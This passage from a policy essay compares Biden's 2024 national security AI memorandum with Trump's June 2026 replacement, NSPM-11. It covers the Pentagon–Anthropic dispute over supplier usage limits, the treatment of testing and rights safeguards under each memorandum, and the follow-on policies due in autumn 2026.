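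The reply justifies buying the models, but it does not justify letting the sellers decide how much electricity the country must provide for them or what counts as a safe product. A company's advice on those questions may be correct, but officials need to be able to check it, which is a reason to have independent tests and more than one supplier. Dependence also gives a company a say over how the government uses its product, as the Pentagon found in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI supported the use of AI in national security but still wanted governments to use it in ways that strengthened democratic accountability.

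### Attacked from both sides

Patrick Toomey of the ACLU thought the memorandum did not go "nearly far enough" to protect people from harmful AI, while Pugh worried about going too far. These opposing concerns might suggest that Biden got the balance about right.

The critics were mostly talking about different rules, so complaints from both sides do not show that the memorandum struck the right balance. It may have made two separate mistakes. Suppose an agency takes a year to approve harmless translation software for a secret network, but only an afternoon to waive a bias check on software for a terrorism watchlist. A China hawk will complain about the delay and a civil-liberties lawyer about the waiver. Both will be right, and the agency could satisfy both by approving the translation software faster and taking more care over the waiver.

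Even where critics disagree about the same rule, the middle position depends on whose views are counted. The memorandum looks fairly central among the experts in Just Security's collection. But the China commission would have wanted far more competition, and the twelve organisations that wrote to the White House in July 2024 wanted much stricter limits on surveillance. Biden could have moved the memorandum a long way towards either group and still had critics on both sides.

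A complaint is more informative when opponents share it. Hendrix thought that the memorandum's appeals to principle hid its purpose, and Drexel thought that talk of norms was replacing building things abroad. They wanted opposite policies, but both distrusted appeals to values. Castro and Faiza Patel both doubted that agencies would do as they were told. Castro did not see how agencies would reform their purchasing after failing for so long, and Patel did not trust the agencies' internal watchdogs to start challenging them. A different balance between competition and safety would not have resolved either doubt.

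## The replacement of the memorandum in June 2026

The memorandum was in force for 589 days, and Trump was president for 501 of them. He revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office but left the memorandum, a separate instruction, in force. On 5 June 2026, he rescinded the memorandum and its "associated guidance" in one sentence of NSPM-11, with immediate effect. He did not list the guidance, but it must include the Framework, the memorandum's companion.

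### What observers expected

Shaw's forecasts in early 2025 ranged from most of the testing provisions surviving to the whole memorandum being repealed, so some were bound to come true, but the reasoning behind them has proved largely sound. Tests that served national security and were voluntary for companies survived, though in CAISI's agreements and Trump's order of 2 June rather than in NSPM-11.

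NSPM-11 dropped the provisions on bias, as Shaw had expected, and uses the word in a different sense. Biden's staff had worried about software that makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. NSPM-11 forbids the security agencies to use AI to "embed ideological bias", which apparently refers to models that push a political view.

It is harder to tell how far agencies ignored the memorandum while it lasted. The intelligence agencies kept its safeguards in their own directive. The Pentagon was slow to keep even its own earlier promises, according to an audit published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the department had finished 35 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for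 responsible AI, about 55%, against a target of 76% for the 2025 fiscal year, and that in February the office supporting this work had filled three of its ten posts. The department also had no measure of whether the finished tasks were making its AI more trustworthy. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that the projects falling short included weapons.

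These delays suggest that the Pentagon had few people available to carry out such rules, whoever was president. They do not show that anyone defied Biden's orders, because the 2022 plan predates the memorandum.

The Lowy Institute had expected a bipartisan consensus to outlast the 2024 election. It was right about competition with China. Trump continued to seek computing power, technical talent, faster purchasing and protection from spies, but he dropped most of the limits Biden had placed on the agencies.

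### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

About four months before Trump replaced the memorandum, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a public dispute over who decides how the armed forces may use an AI model. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told his department to adopt a new policy on the terms AI suppliers must accept, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States, but the Pentagon demanded the freedom to use the model for "all lawful purposes".

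Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, and the dispute became a legal battle. Nguyen and Horowitz recount the dispute in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about uses of AI that the law allows, or that the government's lawyers believe it allows. Suppose that an agency buys location data on a million Americans from a commercial broker and wants to use a model to work out who visits whom. Under the Pentagon's terms, the agency could go ahead if it read the law as allowing this. Anthropic's terms would let the company object that this was mass surveillance, even if a court would have permitted it.

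The Pentagon's argument is serious because voters can remove a government and judges can overrule it, while a company answers mainly to its owners. Commanders also cannot base plans on a tool that its supplier might withdraw during a war. But voters and judges are a weak check on secret programmes they never hear about, and a supplier may be one of the few outsiders who know enough to object.

The Pentagon was entitled to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere. Labelling the company a risk went further, because it treated a contract dispute as a threat to military systems. Biden's memorandum had not settled whether a supplier could impose limits like Anthropic's, and Trump's memorandum addressed that question.

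### The two texts compared

| Subject | NSM-25 and the Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Lead in safe AI, use it with safeguards, and build international governance | Speed up adoption and secure a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" |
| Testing companies' models before release | Voluntary, led by AISI, with classified tests by security agencies | No programme, though agencies may run joint exercises with willing companies |
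| Testing systems that agencies adopt | Required for high-impact uses, including checks for bias | Required for security, reliability and function |
| Rights safeguards | A checklist for high-impact uses, with reported waivers | Existing law, with commanders and agency heads accountable, and details left to later policies |
| Prohibited uses | Nine, including some profiling and removing humans from nuclear decisions | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
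| Weapons | Left to Directive 3000.09, apart from the nuclear ban | An updated Directive 3000.09, with yearly reviews, and nothing on nuclear weapons |
| Company limits on government use | No rule | No company may be able to disable a system that the armed forces depend on |
| International governance | Promote shared norms, and follow the declaration on military AI | Work with allies against threats from foreign AI |

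Neither memorandum names China. NSPM-11 never uses the word "safety", which Justin Hendrix counted 45 times in Biden's memorandum. The omission exaggerates the difference, because Trump kept some of the same ideas under other names. Agencies may adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". "Controllability" means that people can monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary, which is close to what safety researchers want when they worry about losing control of AI. Agencies must also prioritize research on all four qualities.

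The testing requirement is also substantive. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the NSA's director, had to propose standard methods for testing national security AI. Officials also had to plan a test range if Congress funded it.

But these tests serve the government as a user. They check that a system is secure, available, and able to work with other systems, and that it performs "as required". The agency sets those requirements. If it doesn't require equal accuracy across ethnic groups, the watchlist software described earlier could pass every test while wrongly flagging one group far more often than the others.

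NSPM-11 hardly covers the separate task of testing models for dangers to the public. The closest provision directs agencies to partner with willing companies to protect the companies' best models from theft and "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. The memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department, which Biden had put in charge of pre-deployment testing.

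Biden had already left each agency to judge whether a system was fit for its own use. NSPM-11 develops those agency assessments and leaves the testing of frontier models to CAISI and to the order Trump had signed three days earlier. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, is therefore only partly right to describe the change as bringing testing "in-house".

The deadlines show the same shift. NSPM-11 contains eleven dated items, four due within 90 days and seven within 120. None requires testing a company's model before release. Ten of the 26 dated tasks in the main sections of Biden's memorandum concerned testing models.

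### A rule against switching systems off

Trump responds to the Anthropic dispute in section 2(c). Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval.

The word "capability" makes this rule demanding. A contract can forbid a supplier from switching off its model, but a supplier that runs the model on its own computers could still do so and face the consequences in court. To remove the capability, an agency would probably need its own copy of the model on computers it controls. However, NSPM-11 allows "contractual clauses or other means", so officials may accept a contractual promise instead.

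Part of the rule makes military AI safer by requiring officials to approve changes to a model. Without that requirement, a company could quietly update a model after testing, and soldiers would be relying on a version nobody had checked. But the requirement can also delay repairs. Suppose a company finds that its model misreads a common symbol on maps that officers use to plan air strikes. The company could not correct the fault until officials agreed, and it could not disable the system while it waited. The government would have to understand the problem quickly and act on it, with a responsible AI office that has lately been short of staff.

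It is also unclear whether the rule covers refusals that developers train into a model. A refusal to help select targets restricts the military's use of the model, but it is part of the product the agency bought and takes effect without further action by the company.

Section 3(b) backs the rule with a penalty. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policies in section 2. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that agencies may terminate "for default or for convenience". In government contracting, an agency can terminate for default when a supplier has failed to do what it agreed to do, and for convenience even when the supplier has met all its obligations.

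This provision is broader and vaguer than the Council on Foreign Relations' summary of it as an order to drop companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, though officials may well apply it that way. Section 2 does not require companies to accept "all lawful purposes", and a company that asks for a limit during negotiations has not disabled anything. But section 2 does call for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay", so an official might accuse a company that holds back a model of violating that policy. Trump did not define a "pattern of conduct" or give companies a procedure for answering the charge.

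The order extends to subcontractors. That matters for Anthropic, which had announced in 2024 that it would supply the agencies through Palantir and Amazon.

Under Trump, an agency needs a waiver to keep using an excluded supplier. The agency can grant one for up to a year and has to report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. By contrast, the Framework's waivers had let an agency skip a safeguard.

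This is the clearest case in which NSPM-11 does not put speed first. If the best available model comes from a company that insists on limits, an agency must normally do without it. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had praised the balance of Biden's memorandum, asks how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. Trump's answer seems to be that control over a slightly worse model is worth more than access to a better one that its maker can withdraw. A general might agree, but the loss would be larger if other companies also became reluctant to sell to the military. The memorandum depends on their cooperation, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, noted its demand for "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies.

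### Did the old memorandum slow adoption?

The White House gave two practical reasons for the change. NSPM-11 says "previous administrations" slowed the adoption of AI with bureaucracy and made the government dangerously dependent on single suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* blames both problems on Biden's memorandum in particular.

The complaint about bureaucracy is plausible, since the Framework's checklist took staff time and an agency could spend months on an independent evaluation of a system that turned out to be harmless. But the White House named no system that the memorandum had delayed and no safeguard that had caused a delay. Its own list of achievements includes the Pentagon's announcement in May 2026 of agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, which the White House called "historic". Biden's memorandum was still in force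 at the time. The agreements might have come sooner without it, but it evidently did not prevent them.

The vacancies in the Pentagon's responsible AI office suggest that understaffing could also explain delays. If an agency requires careful checks but employs few people to help with them, good systems may wait while bad ones get a rushed review. Hiring more staff would shorten the wait with less loss of protection than abolishing the checks.

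The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that depending on one supplier is dangerous. Biden's memorandum is hard to blame for such dependence, because it directed agencies to promote competition among suppliers. By July 2025, the Pentagon had announced contracts with four AI companies.

### Lost guardrails and questions of trust

EPIC, a civil-liberties group, said that NSPM-11 paid "lip service" to constitutional rights and gave agencies little guidance on how to protect them. Trump had replaced the Framework's bans and checklist with a general duty to obey the law, which agencies already had.

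The group also objected to the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional rights also protect many noncitizens in the United States. A president cannot take those rights away by leaving noncitizens out of a memorandum, and NSPM-11 requires AI systems to operate within applicable law. The omission matters more where the law is unclear and officials rely on instructions. The Framework had treated decisions about a person's immigration status as high-impact, and those decisions mostly affect noncitizens.

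Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the memorandum. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* praised its plans to update military policies and bring in technical experts. Rocco was judging whether agencies would understand what they were buying, while EPIC focused on what would happen to people when agencies used AI on them. NSPM-11 does far more to address Rocco's concern than EPIC's.

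Nguyen and Horowitz were less alarmed than EPIC, but both had reservations about the White House's approach. Nguyen saw NSPM-11 as an attempt to manage the government's dependence on companies whose models it could not build itself, not simply as a push to move faster. In his view, the administration had treated speed and safeguards as joint requirements instead of a trade-off, which is nearly what Sullivan had told the War College in 2024. But he thought the standard would only be as good as the means of checking it, and that the memorandum had left open who decides what counts as lawful use: the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress.

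Horowitz found "more continuity than change" in policy for the security agencies. He wrote that experts from both parties had long argued that humans should be responsible for military AI, and that a chain of command running from voters through the president to the soldier was consistent with Biden's memorandum. But he doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out the policy. Commanders are accountable only if somebody is willing to enforce it, and Horowitz thought the administration had spent eighteen months acting as though nothing constrained presidential power.

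His judgement fits purchasing, computing and the testing of systems for military use, but it fits the rights safeguards badly. Besides relying on commanders, the Framework had required agencies to test for particular faults before those faults harmed anyone. Accountability often begins only after something has gone wrong, and a commander cannot correct an ethnic bias that nobody was required to look for.

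### The policies due by autumn

NSPM-11 left most of the detail to later documents. Those with a 90-day deadline were due by 3 September 2026, and those with a 120-day deadline by 3 October.

The update to Directive 3000.09 attracted the most attention. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if the new directive sped up the fielding of weapons, shortened their testing, or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force.

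In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator had "always been in the loop". That claim went beyond the rule, which in its 2024 form allowed weapons to choose and attack targets on their own once someone had activated them. If even the department's spokesmen describe the policy inaccurately, Horowitz was probably right that a clearer text would help. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the Pentagon's definitions needed an update but not an overhaul.

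Some in Congress also wanted the directive updated. On the day Trump signed NSPM-11, the House Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would require the Pentagon to do so but leave it much discretion. A Senate committee backed more specific rules, but it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass them.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline for the new directive. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, does not mention one. It describes the timetable for a new headquarters that would bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. Officials aimed to choose its commander by 7 January 2027 and have it operating by 1 October. They also planned to ask Congress for new powers, but noted that Hegseth could delegate existing ones if Congress did not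 act.

The Framework's replacement had not appeared publicly by early December, three months after its deadline. Trump had assigned the policy to the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for the government's secret computer systems. A week later he signed another memorandum, NSPM-12, which re-established that committee as part of a wider overhaul of cybersecurity, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. The reorganisation may have slowed the work. Officials may also have finished the policy without publishing it, since NSPM-11 required them to issue it but did not require publication.

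The policy's contents will determine how much of EPIC's criticism still applies. Trump asked for it to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules still require extra precautions for high-impact uses, so a policy that matched them would restore some of what the Framework had required. But "as far as appropriate" gives the policy's drafters wide discretion to leave those precautions out.

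Trump rescinded the Framework immediately but told agencies to revise their own policies only after the new guidance came out, which left their legal obligations unclear in the meantime. The intelligence agencies' directive of January 2025, which required the Framework's safeguards, may have remained in force even though the Framework had been rescinded. Or it may have counted as "associated guidance" and lapsed on the same day. NSPM-11 does not settle the question, and an official who wanted to skip a bias check could argue that the directive had lapsed.

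Several of the documents due in October are harder to judge from outside. Agencies had to submit their testing methods and a strategy for managing AI risks to White House officials for review before publication, so they could have met the deadline without publishing anything. The promised annex is classified and will stay secret. The secrecy also extended beyond military systems. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported it in the separate process for advanced models.

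On 5 October the White House put Jay Clayton in charge of its AI policy. Clayton is the Director of National Intelligence, whose office shared responsibility for many of these documents. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that he would lead a task force with 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities. The appointment could help get unfinished policies released. It also gives the head of the agencies that use AI in secret a leading role in deciding what limits they should face.

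### Does the contrast clear Biden's memorandum?

Small Wars Journal described the change as a shift from governance first to "speed of adoption first". If that description is right, Biden's memorandum did not put speed first.

That conclusion does not follow, because a policy can strongly favour competition and still have a successor that favours it more. New administrations also tend to exaggerate how much they differ from their predecessors, and Horowitz advised readers to look past the "rhetorical flourishes" in the White House's attack on Biden's memorandum.

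Trump was openly committed to beating America's rivals, yet he kept measures meant to ensure tested, controllable systems and accountable commanders. A government that cares only about winning has good reasons to want these things, since a targeting system that fails is useless to an army. Their inclusion in the 2024 memorandum is therefore weak evidence that Biden valued safety for its own sake.

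The measures Trump dropped are better evidence. Biden had ordered bias tests, independent evaluations, reports on waivers and nine bans, even though the first three take up time and several of the bans ruled out things an agency might have found useful. On the government's own use of AI, the comparison therefore counts against the view that Biden put the race first.

The replacement shows much less about frontier models. Trump had addressed their testing in a separate order on 2 June, and neither his testing programme nor Biden's required companies to take part.

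### Did competitive reasoning make the change easier?

A critic of Biden could accept all this and still hold him partly responsible for what followed. His staff had defended safeguards as a way to adopt AI faster. Trump judged the safeguards by the same standard and concluded that they were slowing adoption. Sullivan had warned that rivals were unlikely to follow American principles, and NSPM-11 similarly accuses them of using AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Sullivan offered this as a reason to move faster while keeping those principles, but it works at least as well as a reason to loosen them.

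The order of events makes it hard to argue that the memorandum's competitive reasoning made it vulnerable. Trump revoked the 2023 order, which Biden had presented mainly as a safety measure, on his first day in office, while the memorandum lasted another 501 days. The comparison is imperfect, because the order also imposed duties on companies and Republicans had campaigned against it. But a memorandum that rested mainly on civil rights would hardly have fared better in January 2025.

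Other events explain the timing better. The Pentagon had adopted a strategy in January 2026 that called for an "AI-first" fighting force. The dispute with Anthropic then gave the White House a reason to rewrite the terms for suppliers. The memorandum's legal form let Trump cancel it without anyone's approval, and he could have done so just as easily if Biden had never mentioned competitors.

A statute would have been harder to remove than the 2024 memorandum. Nguyen wants Congress to put the main parts of NSPM-11 into law, including its accountability rules and its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. That would keep the next president from simply revoking them, but a law against "unlawful" surveillance adds little unless Congress also decides which surveillance is unlawful. The Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed about surveillance that the government might consider legal.
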